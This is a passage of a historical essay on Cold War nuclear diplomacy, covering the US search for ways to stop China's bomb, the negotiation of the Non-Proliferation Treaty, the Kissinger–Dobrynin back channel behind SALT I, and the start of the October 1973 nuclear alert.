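The Soviet Union at first helped China plan a plutonium plant and promised it a sample bomb. The aid agreement began to break down in June 1959, and the Soviet Union never delivered the bomb or the plant's main components. In August 1962, when the Soviet government started to respond favourably to American proposals for a non-proliferation treaty, China protested bitterly. On 31 July 1963 the Chinese government denounced the test ban as a fraud and called instead for the complete destruction of nuclear weapons.

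According to Burr and Montford, both France and China saw the test ban as superpower hypocrisy. The two countries had a point, since by 1963 the United States had conducted 331 atmospheric tests and the Soviet Union 221, by the National Security Archive's count, and both planned to continue testing underground. China had not yet tested a nuclear weapon.

China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964 and held 22 more atmospheric tests, the last in 1980. Burr and Montford count 50 French atmospheric tests in the South Pacific from the mid-1960s, but that figure probably includes four that France held in Algeria before the treaty. France stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1974.

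Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973 over fallout from its nuclear tests. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and went on testing that summer, although the judges had told it to avoid spreading fallout over the two countries while the case was open. In 1974 French leaders announced that their tests would move underground. The court ruled that December that these public statements bound France, so the judges had nothing left to decide. France never signed the test ban, but it had accepted the ban's main rule by committing to test only underground.

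The Nixon administration secretly used the French tests to collect data on the effects of nuclear weapons. In 1972 the State Department objected that this amounted to "participation" in tests of the kind the treaty prohibited, but Kissinger overruled the objection.

### The search for a way to stop China's bomb

Kennedy hoped the test ban would put pressure on China, and also considered using force. He had raised the Chinese programme with Khrushchev at Vienna in June 1961 and found him uninterested. That September George McGhee, the official who had argued for the hotline, suggested encouraging and perhaps helping India to test a bomb before China did, to reduce the psychological effect of a Chinese test. Rusk refused to allow even a quiet approach to the Indians. Helping a country to get the bomb, he wrote, "would start us down a jungle path from which I see no exit".

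In early 1963 the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs how the United States might force China to sign a test ban. On 29 April they listed sabotage, a naval blockade, an invasion by the Chinese Nationalists who ruled Taiwan, air raids on nuclear plants and a tactical nuclear strike. General LeMay, who forwarded the list, thought open force "unrealistic", because China might sign under pressure and then break the treaty. He also feared that an American attack would lead to a wider war. China would be more likely to submit quickly if the Soviet Union cooperated, but the Chiefs doubted that Moscow would.

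McGeorge Bundy nonetheless proposed a private exchange on China to Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, over lunch on 17 May. Dobrynin turned the conversation to the Multilateral Force, the planned NATO fleet with nuclear missiles, and said it made the Chinese problem harder for Moscow to deal with. Arthur Barber, a Pentagon official, then wrote a paper whose final option was joint US-Soviet air strikes on Chinese installations. He believed that Moscow would never agree unless Washington dropped or changed the fleet. Kennedy raised the possibility of giving up the fleet at a meeting before Harriman left for Moscow, but Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved.

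Harriman's approach to Khrushchev that July was no more successful. Historians disagree about how serious Kennedy was about it, and his instruction did not specify a military strike. Khrushchev played down his quarrel with Beijing and said he could not help isolate China while France also stayed outside the test ban. Burr and Richelson add that Khrushchev could hardly have survived politically if he had plotted against another communist state, and some of his colleagues were already dismayed by the quarrel.

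The United States kept planning without him. On 31 July 1963 William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and a Pentagon official, asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to attack the Chinese plants with conventional bombs. The plan they finished in December required so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack as well.

In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader Chiang Kai-shek, came to Washington and proposed commando raids. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly so far inland without the Chinese shooting down their aircraft. He wanted no repeat of the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing in Cuba that he had approved in 1961. The CIA and Chiang nevertheless agreed to set up a joint planning group.

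The planners knew too little about their target. American analysts assumed that China would use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers had, and they mistook a fuel plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. China was enriching uranium at Lanzhou. The Americans had photographed that plant but thought it was years from producing material for a bomb. A raid on Baotou would have damaged the Chinese programme but left the Lanzhou plant, which supplied the uranium for the first bomb, intact.

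Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, questioned the need for an attack. He argued in a study finished in October 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia. American forces could strike China, but China could not strike back at the United States, so Beijing would very probably use its weapons only if someone attacked the mainland. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) reports that Rusk received the study favourably, but the title overstates the study's effect, because by late summer 1964 President Johnson was campaigning for election and wanted no confrontation, and Moscow was still ignoring proposals for joint action.

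China tested its bomb two days after Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power. American intelligence was startled that the device used uranium. Officials discussed using force for some months more, but the most senior now considered it only if China attacked its neighbours first. McGeorge Bundy later described the whole discussion as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The Joint Chiefs had in fact drawn up a serious plan, but Burr and Richelson found no order from either president to carry it out.

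### The dispute over West Germany

After the Chinese test, American officials worried about which country would be next. According to ACDA, its director, William Foster, argued in November 1964 for a new attempt at a complete test ban, because a ban might force India, Israel and Sweden to decide against building bombs. In January 1965 a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, urged Johnson to do much more to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

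In April 1963, eighteen months before the Chinese test, the United States had given Dobrynin a draft non-proliferation treaty with three articles. Washington and Moscow disagreed about West Germany. American nuclear weapons had been in Europe since 1954, and under NATO's arrangements allied forces would fire some of them in a war, but only after the American president released them. The Multilateral Force would have gone further by putting missiles on ships with crews from several countries. Washington saw this as a way to give West Germany a part in nuclear defence so that it would not want its own bomb.

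In April 1963 Dobrynin explained how the ships might lead to the German bomb that Moscow feared. He said the members would at first decide unanimously but later switch to majority votes, which would end the American veto. The Soviet Union's allies were even more alarmed. In October 1963 Khrushchev told them that he could accept NATO's nuclear arrangements as long as a treaty constrained West Germany, but Poland's leader, Władysław Gomułka, demanded an explicit ban on multilateral forces. Later that month Gromyko told the Americans that Moscow would sign a treaty if they gave up the fleet.

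Washington did not accept this for nearly three years. Ludwig Erhard, who succeeded Adenauer as chancellor in October 1963, wanted the force so much that he suggested Bonn and Washington might share weapons directly if NATO could not agree. Johnson warned him against the idea. France opposed the fleet, and Britain proposed an alternative built around its own bombers and submarines, which Johnson thought unworkable. In December 1964 he ordered his officials to stop pressing the allies, and made sure a newspaper learned of it.

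In mid-1965 McNamara suggested that, instead of owning nuclear weapons together, the allies could join in planning how NATO would use American ones. American officials called this the "software" solution and the shared fleet the "hardware" one. The proposal gave West Germany a say in nuclear planning but no control over the weapons, and the German government took more than a year to accept that it would get nothing else.

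### How the drafts became one

On 17 August 1965 the United States presented a draft treaty to the disarmament committee in Geneva. It barred the nuclear powers from transferring weapons into the "national control" of another state. This wording left room for a jointly controlled fleet, and American officials had discouraged Britain from presenting a draft that would have banned one. The Soviet Union answered in September with a draft that barred other states from taking part in the "ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons.

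Spurgeon Keeny, who worked on arms control for the White House, noticed that the Soviet wording could also outlaw existing NATO arrangements. He told McGeorge Bundy that Moscow might give up that language if Washington gave up the Multilateral Force. When Rusk asked Dobrynin in October whether the Soviet draft was aimed at those arrangements, Dobrynin said it was aimed only at the spread of weapons.

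The non-aligned countries pressed both governments to make progress. In November 1965 the UN General Assembly set aside the American and Soviet resolutions and adopted one from the committee's eight non-aligned members by 93 votes to none. It called for a treaty without "loop-holes" through which any state could acquire nuclear weapons. The Soviet premier, Kosygin, quoted the phrase in arguing against the Multilateral Force in a letter to Johnson in January 1966. Johnson replied by defining proliferation as a non-nuclear country getting its own weapons or the ability to fire weapons without the agreement of an existing nuclear power.

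This definition excluded a German bomb but allowed consultation among allies. In June 1966 Dobrynin told Foster that Moscow had no objection to NATO's present arrangements or to fuller consultation. Some Europeans expected Western Europe to unite as a single state, which might inherit French or British weapons. The Soviets still wanted to know whether such a state could also gain control of American weapons. Foster assured Dobrynin that the United States would never give up its veto.

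In late September Erhard visited Washington and conceded that nobody still expected a hardware solution. The same week Rusk and Gromyko met in New York and agreed to try a joint text for Articles I and II, the core of the treaty. Their negotiators worked on it for a week at the Waldorf Astoria. The text barred the transfer of nuclear weapons, or of control over them, to any recipient, which ended the idea of a jointly owned fleet. It did not prohibit allied planning or American weapons on allied soil under American control. According to Alberque, Moscow gave up the larger goal of weakening NATO in return for a guarantee against German control of nuclear weapons in peacetime.

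Alberque, who worked on arms control at NATO, wrote partly to rebut a 2015 Russian charge that NATO's nuclear arrangements violate the treaty. His argument that Moscow knowingly accepted the arrangements relies mostly on American records. Those records are persuasive here because Dobrynin gave the same answer more than once to American officials, who kept asking for fear of being misled.

On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union put forward identical drafts in Geneva, with the article on inspections left blank. Members of Euratom, the nuclear organisation of the European Community, did not want outside inspectors to replace Euratom's own, and negotiations over the article's wording took up much of that autumn. The two governments presented a full text in January 1968. Secretary of State Dean Rusk signed the treaty for the United States in Washington on 1 July, with President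 Johnson present.

### The bargain in the treaty

The first six articles set out what each kind of member promises.

| Article | Who takes on the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Transfer no nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone; do not help other states to make them |
| II | Non-nuclear states | Neither accept nor make nuclear weapons |
| III | Mainly non-nuclear states | Let the International Atomic Energy Agency check all their peaceful nuclear material |
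| IV | All members | Respect the right to peaceful nuclear energy and share technology for it |
| V | Nuclear-weapon states | Give others the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at low cost |
| VI | All members | Negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race and to disarm |

Article III avoided the dispute over verification that had blocked a complete test ban. In October 1965 Rusk had pressed Gromyko to accept verification, joking that Moscow already got 97 per cent of what it needed to know from America's open society, 2 per cent from officials who could not keep quiet and the last 1 per cent from spies. The treaty required neither the United States nor the Soviet Union to accept inspectors. Inspectors would go to countries such as Sweden, Japan and West Germany, and the Soviet Union had never objected to that.

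Article VI was a concession to the non-nuclear states for accepting this inequality. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr 2018) includes an American document that attributes the article to other states' "fear" of "being frozen indefinitely into second class status". Mexico proposed stronger language on disarmament and on peaceful nuclear energy, and the American and Soviet negotiators supported its proposals to win votes for the treaty. Article VI sets no deadline and requires only negotiations, so the nuclear powers could sign the treaty without giving up any weapons.

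Articles IV and II are in tension, because a country may build reactors and learn to handle nuclear material while complying with the treaty. American officials warned before the signing that a state could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", withdraw, and quickly build a bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008).

### How far China's bomb caused the treaty

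The Chinese test made the spread of nuclear weapons a more urgent problem. It gave India a reason to want the bomb, and within weeks Foster and Gilpatric were at work in response. The United States presented its first public draft of a non-proliferation treaty ten months after the test. Johnson also resented spending time on the Multilateral Force when the war in Vietnam and the Chinese programme needed his attention, which may have made him readier to abandon the force.

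The idea of a non-proliferation treaty predated the Chinese test. Ireland had raised the subject at the United Nations in 1958, and in 1961 the General Assembly adopted an Irish resolution calling for much the same exchange of promises that later appeared in Articles I and II of the treaty. Washington and Moscow were discussing an agreement by August 1962, before the Cuban crisis. Alberque dates Kennedy's "concerted effort" against proliferation to the months after that crisis, so it may have added urgency to an existing idea.

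China's test also did not remove the obstacle, because Moscow still wanted a treaty that bound West Germany. Gromyko named his condition in October 1963, a year before the test, and the Soviet Union still insisted on it in September 1966. In between, the new Soviet leaders became more demanding about West Germany and avoided joining in public criticism of China. In June 1965 they abstained on a UN resolution against nuclear testing because it implicitly condemned Beijing.

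West Germany therefore best explains the treaty's timing. The treaty became possible when Washington gave up the Multilateral Force, which it did mainly because the allies could not agree on the fleet and Johnson had lost interest in it. This is also consistent with the negotiators arguing for three years over wording that affected Bonn and hardly at all over wording that affected Beijing, which was not going to sign.

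The treaty can also be read as collusion between the superpowers, who wanted to keep their own allies and clients from becoming independent. Rusk came close to admitting this in September 1966, when he told Gromyko that their two governments could not force others to sign but would have much more influence with an agreed text. Kissinger later told Nixon that the treaty was "made at the expense of other countries". But Poland under Gomułka wanted tighter limits on West Germany than Moscow did, and Ireland, Mexico and the non-aligned states had their own reasons to want a treaty. Collusion explains why the superpowers cooperated on the treaty while fighting a proxy war over Vietnam, but it explains less well why more than a hundred other governments eventually joined.

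### Who stayed outside

West Germany had renounced the national production of nuclear weapons in 1954, yet it was slow to sign the treaty. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), an American briefing paper from the National Security Archive, attributed this to an unspoken reluctance to give up atomic weapons permanently while Moscow still opposed German reunification. Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger never approved the treaty. West Germany signed it in November 1969, soon after Willy Brandt replaced him.

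India, which American officials described as having "China at her back", refused to join. The Chinese bomb had made the treaty seem urgent, but it also kept out one of the countries the treaty was meant to restrain. Brazil considered the treaty an affront to its sovereignty. Australia's prime minister wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons, though his country later joined.

France and China did not sign the NPT in 1968 either, and the United States came to accept their decisions. In January 1979 President Carter secretly offered Deng Xiaoping help with underground testing, which worried State Department officials who were trying to negotiate a complete test ban. France and China joined the NPT in 1992, almost three decades after they had refused the 1963 partial test ban.

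France and China joined as nuclear-weapon states, because the treaty gives that status to any country that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China had first tested a little over two years before that date. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons, and it has stayed out.

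## Private channels and the SALT agreements of 1972

In July 1968, the month they signed the NPT, the United States and the Soviet Union announced that they would also negotiate limits on their own long-range weapons. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) until November 1969. Official delegations met in Helsinki and Vienna for two and a half years, but President Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, settled the outline of the deal privately through a back channel. A back channel is communication between leaders or their agents that bypasses foreign ministries and official delegations. Kennedy and Khrushchev had used several, with mixed results.

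### Go-betweens, 1961 to 1963

Georgi Bolshakov was a Soviet military intelligence officer who worked in Washington under cover as a reporter. According to *Time*, Frank Holeman, an American newspaper correspondent, had befriended him in 1951. On 9 May 1961 Bolshakov sat on a park bench with Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, who wanted a way to reach Khrushchev directly. In an article excerpted in Hot Air's *We may owe our lives to a back channel with Russia* (2017), the journalist Evan Thomas wrote that they met dozens of times over the next 18 months. The Kennedys distrusted the State Department and used Bolshakov to communicate with Moscow without it.

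Khrushchev also used Bolshakov, giving him an oral message for the president in the summer of 1962. The Kennedys later concluded that Moscow had used Bolshakov to assure them falsely that it would send no offensive weapons to Cuba, according to an editor's note to Dobrynin's *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR Foreign Ministry* (1962). The assurance was probably easier to believe from a man whom the president's brother knew well than from an ambassador. On 5 November Dobrynin reported that a *Washington Post* column had exposed the deception, and he was sure that Robert Kennedy had approved the column. The Kennedys stopped using Bolshakov.

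Bolshakov may also have made the Cuban crisis worse. On 23 October Holeman and another journalist, Charles Bartlett, suggested to him that Washington might trade its missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba. The American Interest's *The Dangers of Back Channels* (2017) argues that the president had not authorised the offer, and that Bolshakov's report of it probably helped persuade Khrushchev to demand the trade publicly on 27 October. But a prominent American columnist proposed the same trade in print on 24 October, so Khrushchev might have made the demand anyway.

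John Scali, an ABC News reporter, became a go-between by accident when he had lunch on 26 October with Aleksandr Feklisov, the KGB's station chief in Washington. Scali told the State Department that Feklisov had proposed a settlement in which the Soviets would dismantle their bases under UN supervision, Castro would promise never to accept offensive weapons, and the United States would promise not to invade Cuba. Khrushchev's letter of that day was much vaguer, but American officials read it together with Scali's report as an acceptable offer.

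Fursenko and Naftali (1995) found in *Using KGB Documents* that Feklisov had told Moscow the idea was Scali's. His cable arrived the following afternoon and sat in the KGB chairman's office for four hours, by which time Khrushchev had already sent his second letter. Kennedy believed that Feklisov spoke for Khrushchev, but the Kremlin did not yet know about the conversation. The mistake did little harm because it only made Washington more hopeful about a settlement.

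When Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin met on the night of 27 October, both men could speak for their governments. Dobrynin reported in his *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962) that Kennedy had warned that fighting could start soon and be very hard to stop, and had asked for an answer the next day. Kennedy told him that withdrawing the missiles from Turkey would take four to five months. He said only two or three people in Washington besides the Kennedy brothers knew of this assurance, and that announcing it would tear NATO apart. He also gave Dobrynin a direct telephone number at the White House.

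A formal note through the embassies would have left a record of a concession made under threat, and the allies could have learned of it. Robert Kennedy avoided a written record even afterwards. Dobrynin reported on 30 October that Kennedy had returned a letter in which Khrushchev set out the understanding about Turkey, and had asked to keep the matter oral. The American Interest argues that Khrushchev had already decided to give in before Dobrynin's cable reached him, and that its warning of war made him act sooner. If so, the secret promise made the retreat easier for him but did not cause it.

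Norman Cousins, the magazine editor who carried messages about the test ban, also led SANE, an American campaign against nuclear testing. In December 1962 he visited Khrushchev on an errand for Pope John XXIII, and Kennedy asked him to tell Khrushchev that the United States president wanted a test ban. They talked for more than three hours. According to *Looking Back*, an article by Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, Khrushchev sent Kennedy the letter that reopened the bargaining over inspections five days later. The visit is therefore another possible cause of the letter, besides the Cuban crisis.

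Cousins returned in April 1963, when Khrushchev was still angry about the dispute over inspections. After six hours Khrushchev accepted that the quarrel was "an honest misunderstanding" and said that the next move was Kennedy's. Because Cousins was not a diplomat, he could hear Khrushchev's complaint without having to defend the American position or committing anyone. Back in Washington he urged Kennedy to make a conciliatory speech and wrote a draft that Kennedy's speechwriter used for the address at American University. Pietrobon (2016) argues that historians have overlooked Cousins's importance, but concedes that he "played only a small part".

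### How Kissinger's channel worked

In February 1969 Nixon arranged for Dobrynin to meet Kissinger privately without telling the State Department, which Nixon despised. Burr (2007), in *Kissinger Conspired with Soviet Ambassador*, draws on records from both sides to describe the meetings. Kissinger would make a proposal, and Dobrynin would cable Moscow and return with the leadership's answer. The two men discussed Vietnam, Berlin, the Middle East and arms control, so they could trade a concession on one subject for a gain on another. Dobrynin observed in February 1971 that the White House wanted to agree on principles in secret and then let the diplomats work out the details.

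The Soviet side was better prepared. Its Foreign Ministry experts knew about the talks and could advise Dobrynin. Kissinger kept the talks secret from the State Department's specialists, and Dobrynin noticed that Kissinger was nervous about discussing details in case he was "caught flat-footed". Dobrynin also wrote fuller reports, and for some meetings he wrote the only record.

By the end of 1970 the official talks were stuck over what to limit. The Soviet Union wanted a treaty on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), the interceptors meant to shoot down incoming missiles, and proposed leaving offensive weapons until later. Some American officials agreed, reasoning that neither side would need more missiles if the other had no defences to overcome. Nixon and Kissinger refused. The planned American defence system, Safeguard, was their main bargaining counter, and they wanted to trade limits on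 it for a halt to the Soviet missile build-up.

On 9 January 1971 Kissinger offered Dobrynin an ABM agreement coupled with a freeze on building new launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). By 10 February Dobrynin had confirmed that the Politburo agreed in principle. Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control* uses Nixon's secret White House recordings to trace the next three months. Dobrynin spent much of that time in Moscow, where the leadership was occupied with a Party Congress, and Kissinger did not receive a firm acceptance until late April.

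The secret nearly came out in May. Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, told his American counterpart, Gerard Smith, over dinner in Vienna that Moscow might link the two subjects. A few days later he talked to Smith for five hours on a boat trip. Smith knew nothing of Kissinger's offer and reported what he heard as a new Soviet proposal.

Kissinger complained to Dobrynin by telephone on 11 May that he could not correct the mistake because "no one knows I have talked with you", according to a transcript published by the State Department. He suspected Moscow of going behind Nixon's back. Dobrynin answered that Semenov had no authority to make an offer and was well known for talking for five hours about anything.

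Kissinger also wanted the Soviet premier's letter to Nixon to specify that the two sides would conclude both agreements simultaneously. Dobrynin told him that changing the text would add another two weeks' delay, so Kissinger settled for the ambassador's assurance and put the American interpretation on record himself.

On 20 May 1971 Nixon read the joint announcement on television as Moscow released it. The two governments agreed to concentrate that year on an ABM agreement and, "together with concluding" it, to agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons. Within days the Soviet delegation was arguing that the ABM agreement should be finished before the parties discussed the freeze on offensive weapons. Kissinger protested to Dobrynin and told the American ambassador to slow the talks on Berlin, where Moscow wanted a settlement.

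### The missing submarines

The phrase "certain measures" left open whether the freeze would cover submarine missiles. Burr writes that Kissinger had initially committed himself to leaving them out, a mistake that State Department officials could have helped him avoid. The omission mattered because the Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year, according to *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, and could have had 80 to 85 modern ones within five years. The United States was building no submarines to match them and could not have launched a new type before 1978.

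The American delegation had to try to recover what Kissinger had given away. In the months before the summit, a Soviet general told the Americans that a freeze limited to ICBMs would be "sufficient". Smith reported this privately in a *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation* because he was unsure what the new wording meant and did not want to raise hopes in Washington. Kissinger flew secretly to Moscow in April 1972, and by mid-May the Soviets had accepted limits on submarines but wanted them set high.

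On 17 May Kissinger (1972) sent Smith, the chief American negotiator, the text of two instructions that Moscow had given its delegation. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, had handed them to Kissinger. Moscow claimed 48 modern submarines, in service or under construction, as its starting point and would retire old launchers only for boats beyond that number. In a *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1972), dated 21 May, Kissinger told Smith that the true figure was about 41 to 43. He wanted the Soviets to retire some older submarines "for Congressional reasons", since a freeze that let them build new boats and keep all the old ones would be hard to defend.

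The last dispute was over roughly 60 old launchers on 20 Soviet diesel submarines. Advice to Nixon, which the State Department later published, suggested leaving these launchers out of the freeze if Moscow put no modern missiles on the submarines. The Soviet starting figure in the agreement, signed on 26 May, included only launchers on nuclear-powered submarines.

### What the two agreements limited

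Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement in Moscow. The treaty had no end date, but the Interim Agreement was to last five years while the two sides negotiated a more complete agreement. The Interim Agreement entered into force on 3 October 1972, after Congress had approved it. The figures below come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* and, for the treaty, from the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties*.

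| Limit | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ABM sites | 2 | 2 |
| ABM launchers at each site | 100 | 100 |
| ICBM silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine missile launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |

Each side could move from its starting level to its ceiling only by dismantling older launchers. The United States, for example, could add 54 submarine launchers if it gave up 54 old ICBMs. At the starting levels, the Soviet Union had 2,358 launchers and the United States 1,710. This inequality prompted Senator Jackson to demand equal limits in future treaties.

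The freeze's missile limits favoured Moscow less than they seem to, because they did not cover bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States was already putting several warheads on each of its newest missiles. The Americans cancelled no programme to accept the freeze, while the Soviets had to stop adding ICBMs. Because both sides could still add warheads, the agreement did not stop the arms race. The parties also failed to agree on mobile ICBMs, which are hard to count. According to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the American delegation could only declare that it would consider deploying them inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

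The two countries used satellites to verify compliance. Each promised not to interfere with the other's means of verification, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022). In 1974 the two governments reduced the permitted ABM sites from two each to one. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, while the United States ran one in North Dakota for about two years and then closed it.

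### An agreement without a crisis

Nearly ten years separated the Cuban crisis from SALT I, with smaller confrontations in between. In September 1970 Kissinger protested to Dobrynin about a submarine base the Soviets were building at Cienfuegos in Cuba, and by his own account told him that relations had reached a "turning point". That December they discussed Soviet naval activity in Cuba again while planning how to improve relations, so the episode may have encouraged Kissinger's January offer. But Burr's summaries of their meetings show frustration with stalled talks more than fear of war, and the Soviet Union had proposed its ABM agreement in December for its own reasons.

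Rough parity best explains why the two sides agreed to a freeze in 1972. Moscow had turned down Johnson's proposed freeze in 1964, when it would have preserved an American lead. During the SALT negotiations Soviet ICBMs rose from about 1,000 to about 1,500, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, while the American total had not changed since 1967. By 1972 the Soviet Union could accept a freeze without accepting inferiority, and the United States had a reason to want one.

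The Cuban crisis may have contributed to the SALT agreements by first speeding up the arms race. Kipp (2014), in *From RYaN to Reykjavik*, writes that the failure of Khrushchev's nuclear adventures helped bring in new leaders who were determined to reach parity with the United States. On this account, the agreements became possible only once the Soviets had caught up.

Satellites made an agreement possible without inspections, the dispute over which had blocked a complete test ban. Both countries had been photographing each other from space since the early 1960s, so cost better explains why the agreement came in 1972. Congress was increasingly reluctant to pay for Safeguard, and Nixon was trying to get something in exchange for the system before senators killed it. He and Kissinger believed, though they were guessing, that economic trouble was also pushing Soviet civilian leaders towards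 a deal against the wishes of their generals.

The American opening to China probably did more to make the Soviets want to finish the agreement than to make them accept its basic terms. In January 1971 Kissinger planned to negotiate with Dobrynin while signalling to Beijing, according to a memoir quoted in the Office of the Historian's *A Key Point in Our Relationship*. He told Nixon that they could "whipsaw the two of them". But the Soviets accepted his outline before his secret trip to Beijing that July. The trip alarmed Dobrynin, and Moscow agreed to a summit by October.

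Nixon also had a personal reason to hurry. In January Kissinger told Dobrynin that the election would take up 1972, leaving only 1971 for serious bargaining. Nixon often mentioned how much Kennedy had gained politically from the test ban, although Nixon and Kissinger thought it had little military value.

### What secrecy gained and cost

Kissinger, in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, credits his private channel with Dobrynin for the SALT breakthrough, the agreement on Berlin and the summit. He has a stake in that judgment, but the State Department's Office of the Historian also calls the channel key to progress. Kissinger and Dobrynin took just over four months to break a deadlock that had lasted more than a year. Because the channel was secret, Kissinger could offer a compromise before officials who preferred an ABM-only treaty could leak it or argue for further concessions.

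Ordinary diplomacy continued alongside the private channel. The Office of the Historian counts nearly fifty meetings of the Verification Panel, the committee that prepared American positions, and seventeen sets of presidential instructions to the delegation. Smith's team and its Soviet counterpart still had to turn a few vague sentences into two legal texts.

Not all of the secrecy served the negotiations. Semenov's conversations with Smith in May 1971 suggest that the official delegations could have discussed the same bargain once Washington had offered it. But Nixon was determined that he, not the State Department, should get the credit. On 19 May Kissinger told Smith about the agreement, and Nixon told William Rogers, the secretary of state, who said little but was clearly upset. Nixon had prepared for this in February by mentioning to Rogers that he might be "writing a letter or something",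 and he now claimed that this amounted to consulting him. The White House kept the secret so well that CBS credited Smith and Semenov with the deal, which annoyed Nixon.

Nixon also gave Moscow leverage over him by deceiving his own government. In February 1972, before Dobrynin met Rogers, Kissinger told Dobrynin what Rogers did and did not know. Dobrynin told Moscow that this was a "unique situation". In December 1970 Kissinger had passed on Nixon's wish that Soviet leaders not receive Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely rival for the presidency. Dobrynin advised Moscow to receive him, because such visits could be "a fairly important instrument for pressuring" the president.

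Nixon also waited until the morning of the announcement to tell congressional leaders of both parties about the breakthrough. The day before, the Senate had voted on a proposal to halve American forces in Europe, unaware that an agreement with Moscow was close. Laird, the defence secretary, warned that it would now be harder to persuade Congress to pay for missile defences. Jackson objected mainly to the numbers, but among the most lopsided were the submarine limits, which Kissinger had begun negotiating in private without expert advice.

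Secrecy helped Kissinger get the first bargain, but it was a poor way to settle the definitions of submarines and launchers on which SALT depended. Experts would have to apply those definitions for years, and Congress would have to accept them. The promise about Turkey that Robert Kennedy conveyed had been better suited to a private channel because his brother could keep it by himself and only a few people had to understand it.

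## The nuclear alert of October 1973

Three days after signing the SALT agreements in May 1972, Nixon and Brezhnev signed a statement on how their countries should behave towards each other. In June 1973 they added an agreement on preventing nuclear war. Four months later, the United States raised the alert level of its nuclear forces to warn off the Soviet Union.

### The rules of 1972 and 1973

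The twelve points of the *Basic Principles of Relations* (American Presidency Project) are mostly general. In the second, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to do their utmost to avoid military confrontations, and agreed that seeking "unilateral advantage" at each other's expense was inconsistent with good relations. In the third, they accepted a special responsibility to prevent conflicts that would raise international tension. They did not define "unilateral advantage" or specify what either side should do if the other sought it. According to American Foreign Relations' *The high point of superpower diplomacy*, the Soviet Union drafted the statement and the United States accepted it without significant changes.

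The agreement of June 1973 also began as a Soviet proposal. Kissinger thought the first draft was a trap to make the United States renounce nuclear weapons, on which NATO relied to deter a Soviet attack with conventional forces. The final text, in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* (1973), contains no such renunciation. Article II committed each side not to threaten or use force against the other, its allies or any other country where this might endanger peace. Article IV required "urgent consultations" if a dispute anywhere seemed to risk nuclear war between them. Article VI exempted self-defence and existing obligations to allies and other countries, so either government could find grounds to do what it wanted.

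On 23 June, the night after the signing, Brezhnev kept Nixon up late in California to warn him that war might break out in the Middle East unless the superpowers pushed for negotiations. Nixon agreed that the matter was urgent but would not decide anything that evening.

### The trapped army

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973 to recover land they had lost in 1967. The Soviet Union flew weapons to the Arab side, and the United States flew weapons to Israel. According to the Pentagon's official history, by the OSD Historical Office, 566 American missions carried 22,395 tons in 33 days, and Kissinger wanted the airlift to exceed the Soviet one by a quarter. Both governments were seeking the kind of advantage they had renounced in 1972.

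By 20 October Israeli troops had crossed to the west bank of the Suez Canal, and President Anwar Sadat of Egypt wanted a ceasefire. Kissinger, who had become secretary of state in September, flew to Moscow and agreed on the terms with Brezhnev. The ceasefire took effect on the evening of 22 October.

On his way home from Moscow, Kissinger stopped in Israel and told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that there would be "no violent protests from Washington" if her forces moved during the night while he was flying. *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr 2003), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, shows that Kissinger had already been stalling in Moscow on Israel's behalf. Fighting resumed within hours. It is unclear who started it, but the Israelis sent large forces over the canal and cut off Egypt's Third Army, about 20,000 soldiers and 200 tanks on the east bank. Kissinger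 later wrote that he feared he might have emboldened them.

Brezhnev suspected that Kissinger had made a secret deal in Israel, and protested over the hotline on 23 October. The next day Sadat publicly asked for American and Soviet troops or observers to enforce the ceasefire. Kissinger told Dobrynin that the United States would veto any resolution to send troops, and that if the Soviets wanted a confrontation, the two countries would have to have one.

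### The night of 24 October

Moscow was seven hours ahead of Washington, so the American decisions came just before and after dawn there.

| Washington time | Moscow time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October, about 10 p.m. | 25 October, about 5 a.m. | Dobrynin dictates Brezhnev's letter to Kissinger by telephone |
| About 10:30 p.m. | About 5:30 a.m. | Senior officials meet at the White House without Nixon |
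| 11:41 p.m. | 6:41 a.m. | The United States orders its forces to DEFCON 3 |
| 11:55 p.m. | 6:55 a.m. | A message in Nixon's name goes to Sadat |
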